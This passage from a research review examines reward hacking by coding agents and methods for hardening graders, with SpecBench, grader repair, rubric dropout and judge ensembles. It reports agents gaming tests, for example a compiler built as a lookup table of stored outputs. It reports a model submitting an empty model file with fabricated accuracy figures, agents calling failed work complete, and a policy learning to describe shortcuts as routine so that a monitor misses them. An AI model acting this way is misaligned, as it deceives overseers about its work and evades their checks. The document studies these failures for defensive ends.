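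On the kernel tasks, the gap between the shares of apparent and real successes grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. Some of this growth comes from how the researchers count, because a task can qualify only once the agent has made the kernel faster by itself, and more tasks reach that point as the search continues. But if later apparent successes had been real as often as early ones, real successes would have grown too, and the gap would have widened much less.

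Some of the kernels may also have been genuine improvements. If a kernel takes up 2% of training time, doubling its speed shortens training by only 1%, which normal variation between runs could hide. Other edits are clear exploits, such as switching off the gradients that training depends on. The 73.8% is therefore best read as the share of improvements that didn't carry over to real use, whatever the reason.

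The researchers also had the agents review their own work for signs of exploitation. When a review followed every marked improvement in the visible score, the exploitation rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on kernel tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench. Reviews after a random 15% of steps also lowered the rate on kernel tasks, but reviews after 10% or 20% of steps did not. There is no obvious reason why only the middle frequency should work, so much of this pattern may be chance.

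### Three programs that passed their visible tests

In one SpecBench task, an agent must write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. During one search, Codex wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones.

Codex also wrote a version that looked up stored outputs instead of compiling programs. To build it, Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard compiler already on the machine, and stored their outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. Given a program, this version computed a fingerprint of the text, looked it up in the table, and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

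AIDE selected the table because it had the higher visible score. Choosing by that score gained 44 points on the visible tests and lost 43 on the held-out ones, a clear case of Goodhart's law. This would have been easy to prevent by changing a number in each visible test before the final grading, which would have made the stored answers useless.

The SQL database is a more typical case. Agents often wrote separate code for selecting, joining, grouping and filtering. Each piece worked in its own test, but the pieces had no shared record of which columns existed and which tables they came from. If a query joined a table of employees to a table of departments and then grouped the result by department, the grouping code couldn't find the department column. One such program passed all of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. The agent had built the features that the visible tests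 required, one at a time, without cheating.

The third program, Claude's C Compiler, came from outside the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 186,000 lines under what SpecBench describes as continuous human supervision. Its developers tested it against GCC's "torture" suite of more than 900 C programs, and it passes all of them. On SpecBench's compiler task, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 held-out ones. This gap of 14.5 points is far smaller than the median of 55 points for agents that used AIDE on the same task.

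However, 150 of those 299 tests come from the same torture suite, so they weren't really held out for this compiler. If it passed all 150, it passed about 99 of the other 149, or 66%. Nearly all of its failures came from accepting invalid programs that it should have rejected. The tests include 61 such programs. One calls a function with three inputs when the function takes two, and another has a break statement outside any loop. The compiler passed over 97% of the tests that use valid programs combining several features.

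The 900 tests in the torture suite check that correct programs run correctly, but none checks that a compiler rejects incorrect ones. The database tests have a similar gap because they never cut the power.

### Does length itself widen the gap?

SpecBench's longer tasks have far more code than its shorter ones, but about the same number of tests. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the benchmark's averages.

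| Size of reference program | Average lines | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines | Held-out tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 5,100 | 53 | 102 | 10.4 | 20.0 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13,800 | 66 | 80 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 45,600 | 54 | 99 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

Longer programs in this benchmark also have thinner test coverage, so either could explain the trend. An average long program has 54 visible tests and would need about 470 to match the coverage of the short tasks. The operating system kernel has 36 visible tests for 110,000 lines. The results support the claim that a grader becomes less reliable if it stays the same while the work grows, but they don't show what would happen if the tests grew along with the program.

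The researchers also expanded the visible tests, first adding tests that combine features, then others about as complex as the held-out ones. They measured the gap on the same held-out suite as before. It fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database but rose by 25 points on the compiler. They attribute the increase to conflicting demands on closely connected code. On several other tasks, the gap hardly changed.

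Both large changes are uncertain. The SQL task has only 11 held-out tests, so each counts for about 9 points and a 26-point change is about three tests. On the compiler task, gaps in individual AIDE runs ranged from 0 to 99 points, so a 25-point change could easily be chance unless the researchers averaged over many runs. The SQL result is at least consistent with thin test coverage, since that task began with 15 visible tests for a 30,000-line program.

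Tests that combine features are harder to pass, but that explains only a small part of the gaps in SpecBench. If each feature works 98% of the time, features fail independently, and each held-out test needs three of them, the program would pass about 94% of the held-out tests, a gap of only 4 points. The much larger gaps in SpecBench must have other causes, such as features that interfere with each other or held-out tests of things that the visible tests never touch. On the compiler task, a fifth of the held-out tests check whether the compiler rejects invalid programs, so a compiler that handled every valid program correctly but rejected nothing would fail 20% of the held-out tests.

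Held-out tests can also be wrong. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a widely used set of programming tasks, are broken. Some of their hidden tests check for details that the instructions don't mention, and others check too little. SpecBench's reference programs pass its held-out tests, which shows that passing is possible, but a test might still reject a reasonable solution that differs from the reference in some detail.

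The agents spent a few hours searching for solutions with fixed weights, without any training on these tasks. Reinforcement learning might make tricks like the answer table common. It might change very little for the SQL database, because when every attempt scores close to 100%, the reward doesn't push the policy toward making the features work together.

### Inability and exploitation

SpecBench sorts manually inspected programs into genuine solutions, programs whose features work separately but not together, programs that miss unusual cases, and deliberate exploits. Deliberate exploits were rare. Weaker models produced fewer genuine solutions and more programs whose features did not work together.

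This looks more like inability than exploitation. An agent that can't design a shared structure for a database can still get each feature to work separately, and the visible tests don't reveal the difference. A user gets a broken database either way, but gaps due to inability should shrink as models improve.

Other benchmarks make shortcuts easier to find, and agents take them more often. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted exploitable flaws in small machine-learning tasks and tested seven frontier agents. Judges found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs. Prompts that drew attention to the results' validity lowered this rate by only 6.2 points, and agents often submitted exploits they had recognized as invalid. Deliberate exploits may therefore be rare in SpecBench more because shortcuts are harder to find there than because the agents are honest.

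Greater ability can also make exploitation easier. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a study by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. An auditing agent examined how models had solved SWE-bench Pro tasks, which come from real projects where somebody has already fixed the problem. In 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions, the model had found the existing fix in the project's history or on the web. Its score dropped sharply when the researchers blocked access to both. The copied fixes are usually correct, but they make the model look more capable than it is.

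Inability and exploitation need different checks. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents short programming problems that they could cheat on by storing the expected answers or editing the test files. A language model judge detected clear cases of cheating very well, and held-out tests added little. This is plausible when the cheating is visible in the code. The SQL programs contained no cheating to detect, so a judge would have had to notice that a large program lacked a shared structure. For those programs, running queries that combine features is probably the simpler check.

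In an example from Thaman, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a model and report its accuracy. It read the script that checks submissions and found that the script never opens the trained model. It then submitted an empty model file with plausible but made-up accuracy figures. The submission passed every automatic check, and only a recalculation on hidden data exposed it. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-Zero described the fabrication as prioritizing a valid submission because time was short. Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification of this kind, so a monitor that reads the reasoning would have something to look for in most cases, but not all.

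Exploits in the main task chains of Thaman's benchmark may have increased because the chains got longer or because the tasks switched to hidden data at the fifth step. Thaman also built chains from much smaller tasks, such as checking dates or comparing version numbers, and does not mention a switch to hidden data in them. Exploits also became more common as these chains grew, though the average at five steps was 2.3%, compared with 8.1% in the main chains. This suggests that length itself has at least some effect, but the evidence is weak because an average of 8.1% corresponds to only about five chains out of 65.

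### Agents that build on their own code

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) comes closer to long projects. Its 69 tasks each consist of 5 to 15 steps on one codebase, and each step is a substantial request with a time limit of two to four hours. For example, the agent might have to write an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then upgrade it to each later version up to 5.5. The agent starts each new step from the code it left at the end of the previous one. The time limits for a whole task total 10 to 60 hours, with a median of 16.

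Hidden tests grade every step, and most of them also check that earlier features still work. The agent passes a step only if it passes every check. In optimization tasks, its code must also run faster than a reference solution.

The researchers attacked their own graders during development, and several early versions failed. For the file server, a background process could overwrite the file that held the grade. For a cryptography library, code that stored its answers to repeated inputs appeared to run 194 times faster than the original, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The researchers fixed each flaw they found. Graders for work of this size evidently need to be tested this way, because careful design alone left ways to pass a step without doing the work.

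Nine models, including several of the strongest available, each attempted every task four times. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, solving whole tasks in 18.5% of its runs, and 38 of the 69 tasks were never solved by any model. Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of individual steps. If its successes had been independent, it would have completed an eight-step task only about 1% of the time, so they were concentrated in certain tasks and runs.

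Together, the models passed 70.2% of steps that followed a successful step and 14.1% of steps that followed a failed one. Either an unrepaired fault that makes later tests fail or a project that is difficult throughout can produce this pattern. The models' overall pass rate fell from 40.7% in the first fifth of a task to 27.8% in the last fifth.

This decline doesn't prove that errors build up, because later steps may be harder. In one task, the agent must reproduce the rules of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum through 14 successive versions. Of the 36 runs, 13 to 16 passed each of the first seven steps, but only 3 to 6 passed each of the last three, which introduce new kinds of transactions and cryptography. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to let agents start each step from a correct program, which they plan to do but haven't yet.

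A failed step also doesn't always mean the program is broken. A single wrong result fails a step, and the first Ethereum step alone has 1,166 test cases. In the optimization tasks, 94.3% of steps produced correct output, and most of the steps that failed had correct code that ran too slowly.

### Reports of success

Zeng and colleagues also used a language model to classify 2,157 final reports from the agents, and compared them with the results of the hidden tests. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it named a failing check or missing feature and stopped anyway. Agents cited lack of time in only 3% of the reports on failed steps. For six of the nine models, the median failed step ended with 77 to 93 minutes unused.

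| Model | Whole tasks solved | Steps failed | Steps failed when the agent reported no problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 43% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 51% | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.4% | 86% | 82% |
| All nine models | 8.7% | 65% | 57% |

If a developer used these reports as the grader and accepted every step that an agent called complete, the false-accept rate would be 52% and the hacked share would be 57%. The reports carry some information, because agents claimed success without reservation in 73% of the steps they passed, which is higher than the false-accept rate. A claim of success from Opus 5.5 is considerably stronger evidence of success than one from Grok 4.7. But no agent had been trained to make these reports convincing, and optimizing against them could make them less reliable.

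The agents usually stopped when their program passed the public tests or the tests they had written themselves. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 built a program that arranges the elements of a web page. The program passed every public test but got the sizes of floating elements wrong. Only 2 of the public tests covered such elements, compared with 22 of the hidden ones. This is the same problem as in SpecBench.

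An agent that misunderstands the specification will probably write tests that contain the same misunderstanding. Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of two inputs in an e-mail command to make its program pass a test it had written, even though the correct order was in a document in its workspace. In another run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noticed that its program returned an invalid number where the documentation required a zero. It accepted the result because the previous version did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left.

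On the same steps, successful runs lasted about as long as failed ones. The main difference was that in successful runs the agent had compared its program with something independent of its own expectations. On a task to implement TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, Claude Opus 5.5 found an established test suite among the packages on the machine, ran it and fixed the bugs it exposed. In a failed run, Gemini 4 Argon had tested its program only against one existing implementation. On a task to modernize an old web application, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a component without being asked, and the upgrade changed the application's response to two requests. In another run, the agent made the same upgrade, compared the result with the original application, noticed the change and undid it.

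## Whether graders can improve as fast as the agents they grade

The test suites in SpecBench stayed the same while agents kept improving their programs against them. Developers can update a grader, and *The Verification Horizon* argues that they must, because no fixed grader stays useful as the policy gets stronger. If developers can fix a grader's flaws faster than agents find them in training, the critics' objection is much weaker.

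### Why graders might keep pace

Developers build learned graders from the same kind of model as agents, so a new generation of models can improve both. The Qwen team had several models grade up to four complete programs for each task and choose the best. Qwen 3.6 Plus chose the best program in 62.6% of tasks, and its successor, Qwen 3.7 Plus, in 67.3%.

Checking a program can be easier than writing it, as Wei argues. A grader needs to find only one serious fault to reject a program, and developers can grade with a larger model than the one they are training.

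When agents exploit a grader, they help developers find its flaws. A policy that passes without doing the work leaves behind a program and a record of its steps, and once developers fix the flaw, it usually stays fixed. The grader also doesn't have to become perfect, because training tolerated many random grading errors in the analysis by Rad and colleagues. Developers mainly need to remove shortcuts that are easier than doing the work honestly.

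A grader can keep up with the agent it grades only if someone notices each shortcut before the agent comes to depend on it. The grader also has to recognize mistakes that the agent doesn't.

### Monitoring how the agent gets its result

Tests for bug fixes check the final code, so an agent that copies an existing solution will pass. The Qwen team removed later changes from each project's history and cut off network access where the task didn't need it. After that, most suspicious behaviour no longer made an attempt more likely to pass. For example, attempts that tampered with the test set-up passed less often than average. But 4.3% of attempts still retrieved an existing solution, and 72.3% of those passed, compared with 60.0% of all attempts.

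The Qwen team therefore added a monitor to the tests. It compares the commands, file edits and network requests in each attempt with a list of known shortcuts, and lowers the reward when it finds a match. At regular intervals during training, another agent inspects recent attempts, especially those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and adds any new shortcut that keeps recurring to the list.

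The table gives averages over three sets of bug-fixing tasks. The totals in the third row are sums of the first two.

| Share of attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without triggering the monitor ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed but triggered the monitor ("hacked") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |
| Triggered the monitor, whether or not they passed | 37.76% | 1.31% |

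The total pass rate fell by almost 8 points, so a developer looking only at the tests would have concluded that the monitor made the agent worse. Some of the rise in clean successes doesn't reflect greater skill, because without the monitor the agent sometimes took shortcuts on bugs it could have fixed honestly, and these cases count against its clean score.

A more serious problem is that the same monitor lowers the reward in training and decides which successes count as clean, so a policy that had learned shortcuts the monitor doesn't recognize would also get a high clean score. The lower total pass rate is some evidence against this, since a policy that replaced every detected shortcut with an undetected one would have kept passing about 69% of the time. But nobody has confirmed the result independently of the monitor. A human audit of the clean successes, or a test where the policy can't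 access any known solution, would be much stronger evidence.

### Repairing the tests during training

In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on 256 small Python projects whose graders had known kinds of flaws. They had first fine-tuned the policy on 8,000 honest solutions and 3,000 exploits, so it began with some knowledge of shortcuts. An auditor with the true answers scored every attempt but had no influence on the main training runs.

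The researchers tested several ways to penalize exploits. When a monitor read the policy's reasoning along with its code, the policy learned to describe shortcuts as routine engineering, and after 67 training steps the monitor caught fewer than 1% of these shortcuts. It caught many more when the researchers removed the comments from the same code. Penalties based only on the code, or on what happened when it ran, kept exploitation below 0.3%. This is encouraging for the Qwen team's monitor, which relies on recorded actions. However, the code-only monitor also wrongly flagged 5.6% of valid solutions, about 86 for every exploit it caught.

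The method that Lu and colleagues propose leaves the reward for an exploit unchanged and fixes the grader for later attempts. This gives the policy no immediate reason to hide what it does. When an attempt passes but behaves suspiciously as it runs, a 32-billion-parameter model proposes a repair. The repair takes effect only if it meets three conditions:

- the instruction and the existing test requirements stay intact;
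- the exploit now fails;
- a known good solution still passes.

The last two conditions also protect against false alarms. If the suspicious attempt was valid, a repair would have to fail it while passing another valid solution, which a fair test can't do. In two runs, the checks rejected all the repairs proposed in response to 448 false alarms. The system copies each successful repair to similar projects, so 11 original repairs were enough to protect all 256.

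The last column of the table shows how many of 120 held-out tasks the policy truly solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Protection during training | Exploits during training | Held-out tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | – | 24.2% |
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Penalty based on reasoning and code | 39.6% | 24.2% |
| Penalty based on how the code runs | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Repair before training, project by project | 37.2% | 20.8% |
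| Repair before training, copied to similar projects | 0.05% | 41.7% |
| Repair during training, project by project | 0.30% | 44.2% |
| Repair during training, copied to similar projects | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Lu and colleagues emphasize that repairs made before training miss flaws that only a trained policy exposes. Repairing graders one project at a time before training fixed only 9 of the 256. The same approach during training repaired 81 and nearly eliminated exploitation, so the timing of repairs mattered. Copying the early repairs to similar projects largely made up for the bad timing. It protected 192 graders, more than twice as many as project-by-project repair during training, but the policy did not solve more held-out tasks. The margins of error for the three successful versions overlap widely, so it is unclear which is best.

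Repairs can still come too late. In another run, the researchers began repairing the graders only after the policy had learned to exploit them. Exploitation in training fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps, but after 80 steps with repaired graders, the policy still exploited the unrepaired graders of the held-out tasks in 85.7% of attempts. If this holds for larger agents, repairing graders after a long delay won't remove an agent's learned tendency to exploit them.

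Another 32 projects had secure graders but only two or three tests each. In one, the task was to write a mathematical function, and both visible examples had the answer 1. The policy found a formula that returned 1 for every input of the same form, although the correct answer for the next such input is 5. To catch errors like this, the system generated new inputs from the task instruction, found those on which passing programs disagreed, and turned them into tests. Exploitation fell from 22.3% to 2.1%.

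This is good evidence that graders can improve during training, but the conditions favoured the grader. The repair model was eight times as large as the policy, and each attempt was a single edit to a small project. The new tests also took their expected results from a reference solution. A company that wants a new product seldom has a reference solution, and comparing attempts with one another won't reveal a mistake they all make.

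### A judge that operates the page

The Qwen team compared web page judges that look at code or screenshots with one that tests a working page. A planning model uses the instruction and a description of the page to write a complete list of actions, such as filling in a form or opening a menu. A program carries out the list in a real browser and records what happens. A judge model then scores the recording and the source code against a checklist. The team had all the actions planned in advance because letting the judge choose each one as it went along would have cost more and allowed early mistakes to affect later actions.

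In reinforcement learning, policies trained against the static judges wrote longer and longer code, which raised their grades. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher. A long style sheet may look thorough to a judge that only reads the code, but an interactive judge can check whether the buttons work.

The team also had an intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus write four pages for each task, used the interactive judge to select among them, and trained the model on the selected pages. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. This result is stronger evidence than the training curves because people did the final scoring, but it tests only one round of light selection. Over many rounds of training, a policy might find weaknesses in the interactive judge too.

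One such weakness is the fixed list of actions. If a page shows an unexpected message after the second click, the remaining clicks may test nothing useful. The judge also receives only sampled frames from the recording, which show only the features that the planner's actions use. A policy could therefore learn to make the obvious path through a page work well and neglect the rest.

Over 671 tasks, the team's static judge ranked eight models in nearly the same order as human evaluators, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But when people compared two individual pages, the judge agreed with them only 34% to 41% of the time, though ties may account for some of the disagreement. Reinforcement learning depends on comparisons between individual outputs, so a judge that ranks models well may still be a poor guide for training.

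### An agent that grades whole repositories

A grader of long programs must decide for itself what to test. The Qwen team measured how well an agent does this on 104 tasks that each require a complete code repository, with up to four programs per task from various models. Each task came from an existing project, so the team could compare the agent's grades with the results of the project's own tests.

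The early grading agents kept making the same mistakes. They read code without running it, or wrote only a few trivial tests, so plausible but faulty programs passed. Some tested individual functions without noticing that the program failed to start. Others repaired a program before grading it, relied on the tests that came with it, or excused a failed test as an acceptable design choice. Agents also read so much code that they had little room left for the parts that mattered.

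The team changed the instructions to address these problems one at a time. In the table, the loss is the percentage of tests the best available program passed minus the percentage the chosen program passed, in percentage points. Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order.

| Version | Change to the instructions | Best program chosen | Average loss | Kendall's τ |
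|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run tests | 57.9% | 8.6 points | 0.379 |
| 2 | Also test the program as a whole | 63.9% | 8.8 points | 0.420 |
| 3 | Don't repair the program or excuse its defects | 62.4% | 8.1 points | 0.440 |
| 4 | Read only the code that matters | 67.4% | 8.9 points | 0.473 |
| 5 | Follow long lists of detailed rules | 59.6% | 9.8 points | 0.471 |

Up to version 4, the agent chose the best program more often and ranked programs more accurately. A τ of 0.473 means it put about 74% of pairs in the right order, if it gave no ties. The extra rules in version 5 seem to have been more than the model could follow. The team concludes that the right amount of detail depends on how well the grading model follows instructions.

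The improvement is less certain than it looks in the table. The agent made fewer wrong choices, but the average loss hardly changed, so the remaining wrong choices were worse on average. With about 100 tasks, chance can easily move the share of best choices by 4 or 5 points. The model scored 67.4% with the version 4 instructions in this comparison and 62.6% in another that appears to have used the same model and instructions.

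Using a better model also helped. With the version 4 instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the best program in 70.4% of tasks, with an average loss of 5.2 points and a τ of 0.579. But a passing grade from even this model, the strongest grader, was weak evidence that a program worked. The programs it gave at least 8 points, the passing threshold, passed only 61.5% of the original tests on average. This figure may understate the programs' quality, because some of those tests may demand details that the instructions left open.

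Which grader is best also depends on how developers use the grades. If they only want to keep good programs for further training, the grader mainly has to avoid passing bad ones. Reinforcement learning needs an accurate ranking of all attempts, including the poor ones. Qwen 3.7 Plus ranked programs much more accurately than DeepSeek V4 Pro did, but the programs Qwen passed were slightly worse on average than those DeepSeek passed.

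To test whether the grades help in training, the Qwen team had a strong model write roughly 19,000 repositories and grade them, then trained a weaker model, Qwen 3.6 Turbo, on different selections. The weaker model scored 11.4 before training and 23.5 after training on about 9,100 repositories graded 8 or higher. Training on an equally large random selection raised its score to 21.6, so selecting by grade added about 2 points and the other 10 came from imitating a stronger model. Training on all 19,000 repositories gave the best score, 24.8, but took longer.

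Here the grader only selected data from another model. The policy never received repeated rewards from the grader, so it couldn't learn what the grader overlooks. The experiment therefore doesn't test the team's proposal to improve the grader and the policy together.

### Rubrics that change

Rubrics are another fixed target. Many contain generic criteria, such as "well-organized", that a policy can meet with the same template for every question. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes such templates less reliable by leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step. The grader applies the same remaining criteria to all answers to a question, so their grades stay comparable.

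On average, dropping criteria at random shrinks every answer's lead by the same proportion, and the training algorithm cancels out this change, so the effect comes from the noise. Suppose one answer leads by 10 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, the first answer loses its whole lead half the time, while the second loses all of its lead only about once in 1,000 steps. Broad improvements therefore get a steadier reward than a trick that satisfies one criterion.

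Yang, Guo and colleagues trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions. A cheap judge provided the rewards. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much graded answers to separate sets of questions. Late in training, dropping about half of the grading criteria raised the stronger judge's score for the largest model from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The largest gain in medicine was 3 points, for a model with 4 billion parameters.

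Rubric Dropout barely changed the best scores during training, but scores fell less afterwards. In science, the largest model's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without it. The weaker judge's score also remained almost 30 points above the stronger judge's. Rubric Dropout therefore slows exploitation without stopping it, which makes sense because a trick with no downside still raises the score whenever its criterion is in use.

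Dropping similar criteria together worked even better. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each is dropped independently with a 50% chance, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Dropping or keeping them as a group raises this to 50%. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most led to a lower score than leaving the rubric unchanged. The researchers suggest that this put extra pressure on criteria the policy was already learning to exploit.

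Dropout can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for missing criteria before training. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect, a second confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric so that the answer fails. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted change.

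In one example, the rubric required only that an answer name Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks. Another rubric required a definition of convergence without stating what a correct definition must contain, so a wrong definition passed. The attacks exposed both problems, and both answers failed under the revised rubrics.

The repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy reached only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad answer. Zeng and colleagues attacked their own graders in a similar way. Their tests for Lua interpreters include some programs that must stop with an error, so an interpreter that runs everything to completion can't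 pass.

The repaired rubrics also helped in reinforcement learning, giving the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three small policies. On one test, they raised the weakest policy's win rate, adjusted for answer length, from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best competing method. The strongest policy's win rate rose from 40.0% to 42.4%, just above the 42.2% for the best competing method.

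Accuracy levelled off after several rounds because the attacks stopped succeeding. This could mean that few flaws remained, or that the attacking model could not find the rest. A policy in training makes many more attempts and may find flaws that the attacker missed, as Lu and colleagues found with tests. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also warn that mistakes by the model that confirms defects can end up in the rubric.

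### Adding more judges

Instead of improving one judge, developers can average the grades of several. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse when this helps. If J judges make errors of the same typical size, with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the error in their average grade is

σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

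Averaging the scores of four judges reduces the variance to a quarter if their errors are uncorrelated, but doesn't reduce it at all if their errors are identical. In tests with real judges, a panel of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

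The harder a developer optimizes against graders, the more their remaining error matters. Afrin and Shihab derive an upper bound on the quality lost when a developer picks the best of K outputs. The bound grows with the square root of v × log K, where v is the variance of the average error under their assumptions. A panel worth 1.5 judges cuts v by a third, so a developer can pick from 181 outputs with the same bound on the loss as when one judge picks from 32. Reinforcement learning optimizes much harder than best-of-K selection, and the bound doesn't cover a policy and graders that change together.

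Disagreement between judges reveals only the errors they don't all share. If every judge scores an output 2 points too high, the scores look the same as they would if the output were 2 points better. In *BAITBENCH*, for example, the two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, but in 23 mostly difficult cases where they agreed, people accepted their verdict only 18 times.

Experiments with several judges fit this analysis. Afrin and Shihab found that, on school maths problems, a panel of five judges selected slightly better answers than a single judge and overstated their quality much less. More elaborate ways of combining the grades did not clearly beat a simple average. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the average judgment of four models, including the policy itself. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the average grade kept rising.

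Changes to the training method can sometimes make up for a weak judge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a policy that fooled a small judge of maths answers by adding brackets and web formatting tags. A penalty on large gradients prevented much of this by discouraging policies whose reward changes sharply with small changes to the weights. With the penalty, a weaker judge led to the same result as a stronger judge without it. However, the method assumes that true quality changes smoothly, and it could encourage reward hacking where the flawed reward also changes smoothly.

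### Missed faults and unstated requirements

A stronger grader can find faults when the instruction, common knowledge or the program's behaviour provides enough evidence. It can notice when an answer meets only half of a criterion, as the stronger rubric judges did. Because the company's instruction forbids the loss of saved records, a capable grading agent could cut the power to the database engine to check that the records survive, which none of the 2,000 tests does. A grader can sometimes apply an unwritten requirement, such as that an answer about Paris should place the city on the right continent.

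Other requirements exist only in somebody's head or in documents the grader can't see. The Qwen team found a coding task whose entire instruction was "do-while loop", though its tests also required an unrelated operator. Another instruction referred to comments in a private chat channel. The team's quality judge is good at detecting unclear instructions and somewhat less good at detecting tests that don't match them. Removing the tasks it flagged improved training on two of three benchmarks and made little difference on the third, but removing a task doesn't reveal what its writer wanted. Lu and colleagues keep the instruction fixed during repairs and say people may need to review unclear instructions.

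Suppose the company also expects its existing reporting software to open the new database files, but nobody tells the agent. An engine with a different file format could pass every test that a grader derives from the instruction. Neither a larger grading model nor a panel of judges would know about the reporting software, so they would all agree on the same wrong grade. The grader can learn about the requirement only from someone who knows how the company works or from the people whose reports stop working.

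## What audits and real use add to the grader's signal

Moya and colleagues prove that if the grader never changes and nothing else supplies information about correctness, training produces the same records whether or not some accepted outputs are wrong. The reporting software is one example of this general limit. Audits and real use can supply some of the missing information.

### Limits of the training record

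The proofs assume that developers record every instruction, output and grade during training, along with the policy's weights, probabilities and gradients at each step.

Suppose a policy can produce only two database engines, one that writes records to disk and one that keeps them in memory. The grader passes both, and the instruction doesn't specify where to store records. The company may be happy with either design. It may need records to survive a power failure, which rules out the memory-only engine. Or it may handle secret data that must never reach a disk, which rules out the disk-based engine.

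Training runs the same way in all three cases. The policy starts with the same weights, so given the same random choices, it produces the same first engine. That engine gets the same grade, which leads to the same update. The same is true of every later step.

An alarm that uses only this record therefore goes off equally often whether the company accepts both designs or only one (Proposition 4.1). If it catches 90% of training runs with accepted errors, it also raises a false alarm in 90% of otherwise identical runs without them.

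Knowing that one of the designs is wrong doesn't help a monitor tell which (Proposition 4.2). If it picks the memory-only engine as the wrong one, it is right about the company that needs durable records and wrong about the one with secret data. Its error rates for the two companies add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

The same problem affects any attempt to correct the policy (Proposition 4.3). Making memory-only engines rarer and disk-based engines more common helps one company and harms the other. No rule based only on the record can guarantee both companies fewer accepted errors without losing correct outputs.

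This limit applies to penalties that developers already use. If training has raised the share of disk-based engines from 50% to 90%, a penalty that pulls the policy back towards its starting point will make memory-only engines more common again. Moya and colleagues also simulated a penalty on large gradients and judged the same training runs under two opposite definitions of correctness. Changing the penalty's strength changed the definition under which results improved. No update reduced accepted errors while preserving correct outputs under both definitions.

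The proofs assume that the grader never rejects a correct output, but dropping this assumption wouldn't make errors any easier to detect. Their conclusions depend instead on the assumption that nobody knows anything about correctness beyond the grades. In practice, people know a lot more. Anyone who reads that saved records must survive a power failure can rule out the memory-only engine, and a language model that reads the instruction might do the same. The Qwen team's monitor also uses its developers' knowledge that copying an existing fix is not a legitimate way to repair a bug. A second grader that makes different errors adds information too. The propositions show that no monitor is guaranteed to work on every possible task, but a monitor can still work well on a particular one.

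### Correcting the update with audits

The obvious way to use audits is to make outputs like the known errors less likely, but this can also make correct outputs less likely because they depend on the same weights. The method that Moya and colleagues propose, projected audit correction, is designed to avoid this. Each update has four steps:

1. Calculate g, the change to the weights that raises the acceptance rate fastest. Ordinary training follows this direction.
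2. Use the audits to calculate h, the change that raises the probability of accepted errors fastest.
3. Remove from h the part that points along g. The rest, written Ph, changes which outputs pass without changing how many pass, at least for a very small step.
4. Update the weights in the direction g − λPh, where λ sets the strength of the correction.

If the correction leaves the acceptance rate alone, any probability it takes from accepted errors must go to correct outputs.

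For example, a policy with two weights might have g = (1, 0) and h = (0.5, 0.3). Removing the part of h that points along g leaves Ph = (0, 0.3). The table gives the rates of change at that moment, in arbitrary units, with λ = 10.

| Update | Acceptance | Accepted errors | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, g | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Simple correction, g − 10h | −4.0 | −2.9 | −1.1 |
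| Projected correction, g − 10Ph | +1.0 | −0.4 | +1.4 |

The simple correction reduces accepted errors but also makes correct outputs rarer. The projected correction reduces errors while correct outputs become more common.

According to Theorem 5.1, accepted errors fall and correct outputs rise whenever

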